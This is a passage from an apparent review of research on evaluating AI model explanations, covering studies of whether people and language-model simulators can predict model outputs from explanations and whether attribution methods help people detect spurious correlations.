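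The high scores on news may have a simpler cause: almost any competent summary includes the key event, so readers would expect it even without seeing an explanation. As in the study of yes/no questions, no group made predictions without seeing an explanation. The prompts also told the models to keep their explanations of summaries abstract and not to mention the topic, so the explanations are general but contain little information about how a particular model writes.

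The low scores for medical advice may be partly due to the test. A model might advise someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up more thoroughly, but tell the same person to stop taking a caffeine supplement once they mention that they use one. All the original symptoms still appear in the question, so the correct answer under the test is the original advice. But a doctor would change the advice too, and few readers would take the explanation to mean that nothing else could matter. GPT-4 Turbo also made errors in preparing the test. It divided only 57 per cent of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96 per cent for news, and only 52 of its 90 new medical questions contained everything they needed to.

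People in this study checked whether certain pieces of information were present, but they didn't predict anything. The formula assumes that a reader would have expected exactly those pieces. The scores therefore measure whether models follow their own explanations more than whether people can use them.

### People with and without self-explanations

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. They asked 28 students, most of whom often used language models, to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no follow-up questions. In the first phase, participants saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and the follow-up question. In the second, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Each time, participants had to choose "yes" or "no", rate their confidence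 from 1 to 5, and briefly explain their choice.

The follow-up questions came in seven sets. Three language models each wrote one set, and the other four contained systematic edits that added background facts, replaced a key word, replaced a word such as "all" with "some", or changed an assumption behind the question. Each set accounted for 100 predictions in each phase.

| Follow-up questions | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
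|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changed assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Added facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced key word | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantity word | 82% | 84% |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations help both people and language models predict a model's answers, but the evidence for people is weak. The table shows a net gain of 15 correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance if about 60 or more answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Confidence rose much more, and little of that increase can reflect better predictions.

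The type of follow-up question mattered far more than the explanation. When the follow-up changed an assumption, people predicted the model's answer less accurately than chance. For example, GPT-4 answered "no" when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace bowling pins. The follow-up was whether they could if they were modified to have the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. The explanation for the original answer included size and weight, but also the objects' different purposes, so a reader can't easily tell which reasons would still apply.

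The participants' comments show how explanations can help or mislead. People did well when the explanation gave a criterion they could apply directly to the follow-up question. When the explanation didn't address the condition that had changed, some wrote that they were unsure what GPT-4 would do. Others switched from a correct prediction to an incorrect one because of a convincing but irrelevant detail. One participant reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

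### Why the language-model judges gained more

Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1. With explanations, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo rose by about 31 points on average and that of GPT-4.1 by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. But these judges could decline to guess, and the calculation counted every refusal as a wrong answer. Here is how GPT-4.1 did when it predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions written by GPT-4, with and without a chain of thought:

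| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it tried to answer | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| Correct among those | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| Correct among all questions | 66.0% | 80.9% |

Most of the 15-point gain comes from the judge answering more questions. If the judge had tossed a coin whenever it declined, it would have scored about 77.6 per cent without the explanation and 85.0 per cent with it, a gain of about 7 points. This is still more than people gained, but the difference is much smaller than in the published averages.

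The judges also tended to predict that GPT-4 would repeat its original answer, though this tendency was usually weaker when they saw explanations. On the questions that people also answered, judges and people made the same prediction only about 60 per cent of the time, with or without explanations. With only two possible answers, random guessing would produce agreement about half the time.

### Predicting newer models on realistic cases

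*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered moral dilemmas about self-driving cars and yes/no questions about short descriptions of people, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave a company. Five language models, some of them among the 18, tried to predict the answers. The study did not test whether human readers could predict them.

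The new inputs came from real datasets and differed from the original in at most two features. Mayne and colleagues chose this method because automatic edits can produce implausible cases, such as medically inconsistent patients, and because inputs that are too different test something the explanation doesn't cover. In an example they take from Chen and colleagues, a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Predicting the model's answer requires knowing its estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't give.

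The measure they introduce, normalized simulatability gain, divides the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanations}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 30 per cent, meaning that the explanations remove 30 per cent of the errors. Across the 18 models, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, an NSG of 11 to 37 per cent. The average NSG varied widely by topic, from 6 per cent for the moral dilemmas to 43 per cent for diabetes.

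Some explanations were misleading. All five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation for between 5 and 15 per cent of the questions, depending on the model. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

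A model's explanations can improve predictions of its outputs even if it has no special knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. In every model family, the models' own explanations helped only slightly more than the replacements. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with those of other models. Across the five families, explanations by other models provided between 88 and 95 per cent of the benefit. Another capable model could therefore have supplied most of what the predictors learned, for example that high blood sugar is a strong sign of diabetes.

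Hong and Roth found the same pattern in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, where models answered questions about a passage of text. GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to another question about the same passage, first without and then with an explanation. The scores are the changes in the percentage of predictions that matched the model's answer exactly:

| Explanation | Change in exact matches |
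|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +18 to +24 points |
| Most influential sentence | +10 to +17 points |
| Post-hoc explanation | +3 to +4 points |
| Most influential words | −1 to +1 point |

Reading Llama 3's chain of thought improved the judge's predictions of Llama 3 by 24 points and of the other two models by an average of 18. In one successful case, the reasoning contained the fact that the passage doesn't mention the office the new question asks about. This practically gives away the answer, so testing on a different question does not always prevent leakage.

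### Where the results disagree

The studies appear to reach very different conclusions about how useful explanations are, but they also measured different things.

| Study | Who predicted | Compared with no explanation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Explainable AI* | 32 students | Yes | −3 to +11 points |
| Chen and colleagues | Crowd workers or GPT-4 | No | 77–93% precision |
| Limpijankit and colleagues | Annotators checked the content | No | 46–93% precision |
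| Hong and Roth, people | 28 students | Yes | +2 points |
| Hong and Roth, judges | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 | Yes, with refusals counted as wrong | About +31 and +15 points |
| Mayne and colleagues | Five language models | Yes | +4 to +11 points |
| *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* | GPT-5 mini | Yes | −1 to +24 points |

A precision of 80 per cent is compatible with a gain of 2 points, since readers might have predicted 78 per cent of the answers without the explanations. The results for people and for the newer models may also be compatible. For instance, if a fifth of the answers in Hong and Roth's study changed between phases, the data would fit anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of about five. The top of this range overlaps with the gains that Mayne and colleagues report.

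The advantage of chain of thought over post-hoc explanations also depends on the task. It was large for questions about a passage, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Hong and Roth found a clear advantage for yes/no questions about general knowledge. A chain of thought about a passage often includes relevant parts of the text or a note of what is missing, which can help answer other questions about the same passage. Reasoning about a general-knowledge question, such as one about eagles, is less likely to contain the answer to a question about something else.

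Still, people and language models have not been given the same test under the same rules. Giving people a few hundred of the patient and employee cases, and requiring an answer to each, would show whether the explanations help them as much as they helped the five language models. Including explanations by another model would also help, since people might find these just as useful.

### What the score leaves open

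When someone makes a wrong prediction, researchers need more than the score to find out why. They could ask careful readers what the explanation implies about the new input, if anything, and compare this with the participant's prediction and the model's output:

- If the explanation implies "yes", the participant predicts "yes" and the model answers "no", the participant read the explanation correctly and it was wrong about the model.
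- If the explanation implies "yes", the participant predicts "no" and the model answers "yes", the participant misread the explanation or didn't believe it.
- If the explanation implies nothing about this input and the participant predicts the wrong answer, they may have generalised too far or simply guessed.

Chen and colleagues collected judgments about what an explanation implies, and Hong and Roth collected people's predictions and reasons. A study that collected both kinds of data could separate these cases, although the crowd workers who made the judgments agreed only moderately.

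A careful reader's prediction may be wrong for reasons other than the explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers, and different explanations, to the same input. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly to estimate the effect of this randomness. Someone who always predicted the most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 78 per cent for one model and 91 per cent for the other. The explanations achieved about 35 per cent for both, so randomness accounts for some of the errors but not most of them. *From Plausible to Actionable* also notes that asking a model for an explanation can make its answers worse, so a test that asks for explanations may not show how the model behaves when people ask only for an answer.

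A high score also has limits, because it applies only to the kind of inputs tested. In Chen and colleagues' yes/no task, the explanations implied no answer to about 41 per cent of the related questions, so these were left out of the score. A precision of 80 per cent therefore covers only the other 59 per cent, but a user may need to know what the model will do on any of the questions.

Rare behaviour is even harder to test. Suppose a loan model treats one applicant in 1,000 completely differently from the rest. A random test of 32 applicants has about a 3 per cent chance of including such a case. At the 95 per cent confidence level, someone who predicts all 32 outputs correctly could still be wrong about as many as 9 per cent of similar applicants. A much larger test would include some of the unusual cases, but getting all of them wrong would lower the average score by only 0.1 percentage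 points. Mayne and colleagues accept that their measure describes average behaviour and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. Researchers can add rare cases to a test, but only if they already know where the model behaves unusually.

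## Can a language model stand in for the human reader?

Prediction tests with people rarely have enough participants to compare explanation methods. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, for example, the margins of error were 8 to 13 points. If people predict about 70 per cent of a model's outputs correctly, and one explanation method is two points better than another, researchers would need about 8,200 predictions for each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That means more than 400 people making 20 predictions each, even if everyone were equally good at the task.

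Language models are far cheaper than human readers. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini in 24,560 experimental settings for about $7. Each setting had 20 predictions, for a total of roughly 490,000.

A simulator is the person or language model that tries to predict the explained model's outputs. A language model can replace people in this role only if its predictions depend on the explanations and the explanations that help it most are also the ones that help people most. Researchers choosing between two explanation methods only need the language model and people to rank the methods in the same order. If they want to claim that an explanation is useful to people, it must also improve the language model's predictions by as much as it improves people's.

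### Student models

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) trained new models to act as simulators. They call the black box the teacher and train a second model, the student, to imitate its outputs. The student sees explanations during training but not during the test. If it imitates the teacher better than a student trained without explanations, the explanations must have contained something useful.

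In one experiment, the teacher classified film reviews as positive or negative with 93.5 per cent accuracy. Each explanation marked the 10 per cent of words that a method rated most important. Some students learned to put their own attention (the weights a network uses when it combines words) on the marked words. Others learned to predict which words were marked, as a second task alongside the labels. For one type of student, these were the percentages of test reviews on which it matched the teacher:

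| Explanation | Attention on marked words, 2,000 training reviews | Predicting marked words, 8,000 training reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| Random words | 92.4 | 94.5 |
| Code for the label | 88.3 | 93.8 |
| LIME | 92.6 | 95.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 93.6 | 95.2 |
| Teacher's attention | 95.2 | 96.6 |

The "code for the label" marks the first tenth of the words if the teacher's label is positive and the second tenth if it is negative. Anyone who sees this explanation can work out the label, so it would get a perfect score in a test that shows explanations of the test inputs, but here it made the students worse.

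A student that always gave the true label would match the teacher on 93.5 per cent of reviews. A student that matched it more often must have reproduced some of the teacher's errors. If the teacher's error rate was the same on the students' test reviews, the best student in the table reproduced at least 48 per cent of the teacher's errors, and the student trained on the same number of reviews without explanations reproduced at least 22 per cent. These are lower limits, but they suggest the explanations conveyed something about the teacher as well as about film reviews.

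However, a student could learn from explanations that no person could understand, such as a list of all the teacher's weights, which would let it copy the teacher perfectly. Pruthi and colleagues therefore used only formats that people can read, and tried several kinds of student. They compared how the explanations ranked across different students and training methods. The average rank correlation was 0.52, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When they changed only settings such as the learning rate, the correlation was 0.95. The best explanation method therefore depends partly on the student, even when every student is a neural network.

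### Language models that read the explanations

Later researchers used existing language models, which can read explanations without special training, as simulators. *ALMANACS* (2023), an automated benchmark, tested four explanation methods on two language models. Averaged across all topics, no method led to better predictions than giving no explanation. These methods included attention and Integrated Gradients, which had done best in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments on film reviews. The two sets of results may be compatible, since the student models in the earlier experiments had trained on thousands of explanations for one narrow task.

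ConSim tests concept explanations, which describe patterns in a classifier's internal activity. Each pattern comes with the words that activate it most, such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and a rating of how strongly it counts for or against a class. The test has three phases:

1. The simulator gets a description of the task and, in some versions, the concepts that matter most for each class.
2. It gets 20 texts with the classifier's outputs and, in some versions, the concepts that contributed to each output.
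3. It predicts the outputs for 20 new texts, without explanations.

Non-negative matrix factorisation, one of the pattern-finding techniques, ranked first overall. Two other common techniques, PCA and SVD, ranked below giving no explanation. GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5 produced similar rankings.

When GPT-4o-mini was given the real class names, explanations did not significantly change its scores. Poché and colleagues suspected that it was classifying the texts itself without using the concepts. When they replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", the explanations clearly helped.

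### Small gains in the replication

Two of the ConSim researchers and new colleagues later repeated the test on six datasets with four new simulators, and broadly reproduced the original ranking of concept methods (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*). They also added two other types of explanation: attributions, and rationales, which are short written justifications from a language model. For each type, they chose the method that had ranked first with one of the simulators, and compared prompts that included its explanations with the same prompts without them. The simulators knew the real class names in this comparison.

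| Simulator | Concepts, in three versions of the prompt | Attributions | Rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | All three significantly better | Significantly better | No significant difference |
| Gemma-4-12B | Two significantly better | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Phi-4 | All three significantly better | No significant difference | No significant difference |
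| Llama-3.1-8B | Two significantly worse | Significantly worse | Significantly worse |

The first three simulators averaged between 0.64 and 0.68 with every kind of prompt, and concepts generally added only one to three points. Llama-3.1-8B was the weakest simulator, so its results may reflect difficulty with longer prompts more than harm from explanations.

The scores without explanations were surprisingly high. In the simplest prompt, the simulator knew only the task and the class names. It had no examples of the classifier's outputs, yet it scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Half of the selected texts were ones that the classifier had got wrong. If $a$ is the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the simulator matches, and $b$ is the share of its errors that the simulator matches, then

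$$\text{score}=0.5\,a+0.5\,b.$$

A simulator that always gives the true label has $a=1$ and $b=0$, so it scores 0.5. A simulator that scores 0.7 must match at least 40 per cent of the errors, because it needs $b=0.4$ even when $a=1$. If it matches only 90 per cent of the correct outputs, it must match half of the errors.

Being good at the task therefore can't explain a score of 0.7, since the simulator must also make many of the same mistakes as a classifier it knows nothing about. The two may share mistakes because some texts are misleading or mislabeled. For example, a surgeon's biography might mention only general medical work, so both the classifier and the simulator answer "physician". Human readers might well make the same mistake, so even a test with many classifier errors needs a baseline without explanations.

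### The shortcut hypothesis

Poché and colleagues suggest that the gains are small because the simulators' predictions depend mainly on prior knowledge of the task, and the explanations change only a few predictions. They call this the shortcut hypothesis.

The clearest evidence comes from IMDB, a set of film reviews. With no information about the classifier, every simulator gave the true sentiment for more than 90 per cent of the reviews. The simulators matched the classifier on only 45 to 53 per cent, whether or not they had explanations. They were judging the sentiment of each review instead of predicting the classifier's output, even when they had 20 examples that showed how often the classifier was wrong.

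The content of the concepts also made little difference. In a test with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's main concept for dentists contained words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another method's main concept contained academic words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", which counted against "dentist". The average score was 0.712 with both methods, even though the first concept seems far more helpful.

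Explanations helped most where the classification was difficult, such as telling anger from annoyance. This fits the hypothesis, because a simulator that can't easily find the right answer should depend more on the explanation. Instructing the simulators to reproduce the classifier's output even where their own answers differed did not solve the problem, and generally lowered their scores.

Poché and colleagues say that these results do not establish that the simulators fail to use explanations. The explanations may add little information that the simulators lack. Predictions can also stay the same because an explanation supports the answer the simulator would have given anyway. To separate these possibilities, researchers could test the simulators on a classifier with a strange rule that no one would guess, and state the rule in the explanation. If a simulator still gave the ordinary answer,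 that would show it was not using the explanation.

The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger models might make better use of explanations. In Mayne and colleagues' study, which included much more capable predictors, explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 points. The tasks and explanations also differed, so simulator size is only one possible reason for the larger gains.

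### Anonymous class names open another shortcut

Replacing the class names with "Class_0" and "Class_1" stops a simulator from answering "surgeon" just because a biography describes a surgeon. The simulator must first infer which label means "surgeon". But an explanation can help it match labels to professions without showing how the classifier makes its predictions.

To show this, Poché and colleagues invented an explanation method whose only concept is the name of the predicted class, such as "surgeon". This doesn't help a simulator that already has the class names, and the score in that case differed from the baseline by a negligible 0.002. But when the class names were anonymous, the explanations revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon", and the method scored higher than every real concept method.

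| Anonymous names | Average lead of the method that names the class |
|---|---|
| Over no explanation | 0.138 |
| Over the best real method | 0.022 |

These figures imply that the best real method improved the score by 0.116, or 84 per cent as much as naming the class did. Some of this improvement may reflect real information about the classifier, but we can't tell how much from the score. The same doubt applies to the clear gains with anonymous names in the original ConSim study. Removing the class names from the explanations would not fix this problem, because a concept with the words "teeth" and "dentistry" also reveals which label means "dentist".

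Poché and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Include many of the classifier's errors in the test.
- Include a baseline that only reveals the labels, so that real methods have to beat it.
- Use several simulators, report their results separately, and give more weight to the better ones.
- Repeat the test with enough different samples, and report the size of the gains as well as their statistical significance.
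- Choose new or difficult tasks that a language model can't easily solve from what it already knows.

The last recommendation matters most because it addresses the cause of the shortcut. Using several simulators protects less than it seems to, since three of the four gave the same prediction about 85 per cent of the time. If they all have the same information about film reviews, they can all take the same shortcut.

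### When an explanation supplies missing text

An explanation can also help a simulator by supplying information that a human reader would have had anyway. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, models answered 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted the second answer in each pair. The prompts in the paper's appendix include both questions and the model's first answer, but not the passage. An explanation that quoted a sentence from the passage therefore gave GPT-5 mini part of the missing text.

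This explains why even a random sentence improved its predictions of Llama 3's answers by 4.5 points. The sentence that had most influenced Llama 3's first answer improved the predictions by 16.9 points, so the choice of sentence mattered too. But an influential sentence is also likely to be more informative than most others in the passage.

Hong and Roth also ran a version of the student test in which a small language model learned from the explanations, then answered the new questions with access to the passage. Learning from the influential sentences changed accuracy by only −1.0 to +0.2 points. This is consistent with the earlier gain coming mostly from the missing text, though training also differs from reading in other ways. Learning from Llama 3's chain of thought still added 15.3 points, but learning from Mistral's added only 3.3.

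The size of the gain also depended on the simulator. With DeepSeek-R1, the influential sentence added 3.9 points, compared with 16.9 with GPT-5 mini, while the chain of thought still added 17.9. The chain of thought helped most with both simulators, but a developer's estimate of how useful a quoted sentence is would depend heavily on which simulator they used.

Single words hardly helped with either simulator. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives a possible reason. In a fact-checking example, the most important words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". This list doesn't show that the model matched "Rodney" in the claim with "Rodney" in the evidence. Other formats mark such pairs. The thesis develops ways to combine the strengths of different types of explanation, including highlighted words and ordinary sentences.

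Sun also includes a study in which people use evidence and explanations to judge whether a model's verdicts are right, not to predict its next one. Even a simulator that predicted models' outputs exactly as people do might not identify the best explanations for judging verdicts.

### Do automated scores match human scores?

Pruthi and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons. They gave 30 crowd workers 40 film reviews with the teacher model's labels and explanations, then asked them to predict the model's labels for 20 more reviews without explanations. Each of the three groups of workers saw a different type of explanation.

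| Explanation | Correct predictions by people |
|---|---|
| Random words | 75% |
| Teacher's attention | 69% |
| LIME | 68% |

Attention was the best method for the students in the table above, but people did best with random words. The human and automated rankings both put attention above LIME but disagree on the other two pairs. However, none of the differences between the groups was significant, and the tests were not the same. The teacher had got half of the reviews in the human test wrong, compared with about 6.5 per cent of those in the students' test.

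*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes the human and automated results as significantly different. That claim is too strong, because groups of ten people are too small to confirm or refute the automated ranking. But the paper's broader argument, that a simulator should get the same information as participants in a human study, is sound.

More encouragingly, the ConSim paper cites work by De Bona and colleagues in which language models' results correlated highly with people's. But it also says there is "no actual proof" that people would rank its concept methods in the same order as language models do. On individual predictions, Hong and Roth's earlier study found that language models and people gave the same yes/no answer only about 60 per cent of the time.

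These comparisons measure different things. Two readers could disagree on many individual questions and still find the same explanation method most helpful. They could also agree on most questions because both know the subject, even if only one of them uses the explanations. To validate an automated ranking, researchers would have to compare the gains from several methods, with a human study large enough to rank those methods reliably. This is expensive, but they could then reuse the simulator on similar tasks with more confidence.

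### How simulators differ from people

A language model has all the examples and explanations in its prompt when it makes its predictions, while people in Hase and Bansal's forward simulation test had to remember what they had learned. An explanation with 30 precise numbers might help a language model but overwhelm a person. Student models are even less like people in this respect, because they can go through thousands of explanations, whereas Chromik and colleagues' online participants spent less than four minutes on average exploring theirs.

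Language models also have a lot of knowledge about common tasks, and may have been trained on the test data. People can tell whether a film review is positive, and in Yang and colleagues' experiment they expected an image classifier to be right about pictures they found easy. The shortcut is therefore partly a human problem too. But people and language models may make different predictions in specialised fields. A patient who knows little about medicine might learn a lot from an explanation that adds nothing to a language model's knowledge. Giving more weight to the better simulators may therefore make a test more reliable but its simulators less like the intended reader.

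People also differ from one another, and Pruthi and colleagues point out that preconceptions could affect some participants more than others. Running the same language model with different examples measures how much its score depends on the examples, but not how much an explanation's benefit varies between people, such as a loan officer and an applicant.

Finally, people misread explanations. Xuan and colleagues' participants often drew conclusions that a chart didn't support. A language model that reads more carefully will give a high score to an explanation that misleads people, and one that makes different mistakes may reject an explanation that people would understand. None of the automated tests above checked whether the model misreads explanations in the same way people do.

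Researchers could instead train a simulator on records of what people do. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simulator that predicts a person's decision from a text and an explanation. It was right 71.0 per cent of the time, compared with 60.8 per cent for a version trained on the texts alone, so it does use the explanations. Researchers could train a similar simulator on the answers people give, including wrong ones, when asked to predict a black box's outputs. They would still need new human data whenever they changed the type of explanation or the group of readers.

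## Do explanations help people find faults they were not told about?

In a prediction test, researchers choose which inputs to ask about, but someone deciding whether a model is fit for use has to choose them without that help. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a tag that a hospital puts on its images. To discover this from explanations, she has to come across an X-ray with the tag, ask for an explanation of the output associated with the tag, and realise that the highlighted tag is part of a general pattern.

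She may never see the tag. If 2 per cent of the X-rays have it and she looks at 20 explanations, the chance that none of them includes it is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67 per cent. The students in the LIME paper who noticed the snow had an easier task, because the experimenters had trained the wolf classifier to base its predictions on snow.

Her task is also much easier if she already suspects the tag, because she can then collect X-rays that have it. Many demonstrations that explanations reveal faults show only that people can confirm a suspicion like this. That is weaker evidence that they understand the whole model than if they had found a fault nobody mentioned.

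### Planted problems in a table of incomes

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset, a trained model and an interpretability tool. The model predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five participants used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature that people can inspect. The researchers built in six problems that data scientists had described in earlier interviews.

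| Problem | What the researchers did | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Set the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Used three different names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into four broad ranges | 3 of 11 |
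| Outdated data | Asked if a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model based on 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |

Participants found 2.5 problems on average, but most of these were in the last two rows, where the question itself pointed to the problem. The 11 participants had 44 chances in total to find the four problems hidden in the data, and they succeeded 11 times. Even then, the questions named the affected feature, and Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

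The participants nevertheless rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw that age 38 had the strongest positive influence on income and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that the result matched SHAP's for age, and concluded that nothing was wrong. The charts correctly showed that the model predicted higher incomes at 38, but these participants mistook a correct explanation for a sign that the model was sound.

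A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience used the same models. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they didn't express suspicions significantly more often or rate the model significantly less ready for use. About two thirds of all participants rated it ready. Only 5.6 per cent could accurately describe what the scores in the local explanations meant. More experienced people read the charts better and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

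Neither study had a group without a tool, so they don't show whether the tools helped people find problems or made them less careful. They do show that people can have an explanation, feel confident about it, and still miss a fault.

### When the methods know where to look

When an explanation could plausibly reveal a fault, researchers can check whether it contains the relevant information before testing whether people notice it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network classified 97 per cent of backgrounds with no animal as the animal paired with them in training, so it had clearly learned to use the background.

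They used structural similarity, on which identical images score 1, to compare the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that puts all the importance on the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. In a more lenient comparison, which weighted the ideal map by each method's own attribution for the empty background, all 15 scored at least 0.78. But the ideal map then depends partly on the method being tested, and the method with the highest lenient score, 0.98, was one of the two that had scored below 0.08 in the first comparison.

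Attributions were less useful for finding another fault, mislabelled training images. When the researchers gave 10 per cent of the training images the wrong label, the maps for those images looked much like the maps from a model trained with the right labels, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. An engineer could examine a mislabelled image and its attribution without noticing anything wrong.

The 2022 study separated known from unknown cues. The researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, which we can call $j$. They then measured how often adding the cue to an image moved the model's answer to that class:

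$$\text{spurious score}=\Pr\big(f(x\text{ with the cue})=j\;\big|\;f(x)\ne j\big)$$

Here $x$ is an image without the cue. A model counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. The table gives the range across four attribution methods for a network that estimates bone age from hand X-rays.

| What the researchers compared | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
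|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's maps with a perfect map of the cue, on images with the cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Faulty and normal models' maps, on images without the cue | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Faulty and normal models' maps, on images with the cue | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

A high score in the top row means that an engineer who suspects the cue can confirm it. The researchers could confirm the tag but not the blur, even though they knew exactly where to look.

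The middle row represents an engineer who doesn't know about the cue and sees only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations do not alert her. The scores are less clear. For the tag, three of the four methods score between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by the paper's own rule of thumb, so the two models' maps do differ. It would help to know how much the maps of two normal models differ, but the engineer couldn't make the comparison anyway because she has only one model.

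Other researchers are more optimistic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues, and proposes a way to score all types of explanation on this task. But even if a faulty model's explanations differ measurably from a sound model's, a person still has to recognise the difference as a sign of a fault and work out what the fault is.

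Explanations can also cause false alarms by highlighting something the model ignores. In a test with dog breeds, maps from a faulty model that used a tag had a similarity of 0.71 to 0.88 with a perfect map of the tag. Maps from a normal model that ignored the tag scored 0.73 to 0.81, so a highlighted tag is poor evidence that a model uses it.

TCAV raised fewer false alarms. The user collects images that share a concept, such as a hospital tag, and TCAV measures how sensitive the model's prediction of a class is to that concept. When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, TCAV detected all but the blur. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as the bones of the wrist, the results gave no sign that the model was faulty. A program called ACE can propose concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of examples.

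Someone who already suspects that a model relies on a visible cue may not need an explanation, because they can measure the spurious score, which tests for that reliance more directly than any of the maps.

### What people did with the explanations

In the 2020 study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw images, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With three attribution methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most people noticed that the maps for the second model highlighted something unexpected, but some recommended it anyway.

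Participants rejected a model trained on mislabelled images more firmly, with median ratings of 1, 2 and 1. They mainly cited its wrong predictions rather than strange-looking maps. Adebayo and colleagues point out that this may depend on the task, since many people can recognise a dog's breed but couldn't check a diagnosis.

The 2022 study recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Some received a warning about possible spurious cues and others did not. These are the median ratings, again out of 5:

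| What people saw | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group that had been warned clearly rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that TCAV can help people who know what to look for. But the TCAV groups rated the faulty model one point below the normal one with or without the warning. The warning lowered their ratings of both models by a point, so the warned group may have rejected the faulty model as much because they were more suspicious in general as because they understood it better.

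Even without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model a point lower than people who saw only predictions. They seem to have doubted the model, but a rating of 3 doesn't show whether they knew what was wrong with it. A smaller study, *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, found no evidence that attribution maps helped people with machine-learning experience choose the better model, though it had too few participants to detect a small benefit.

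### Language models with planted behaviours

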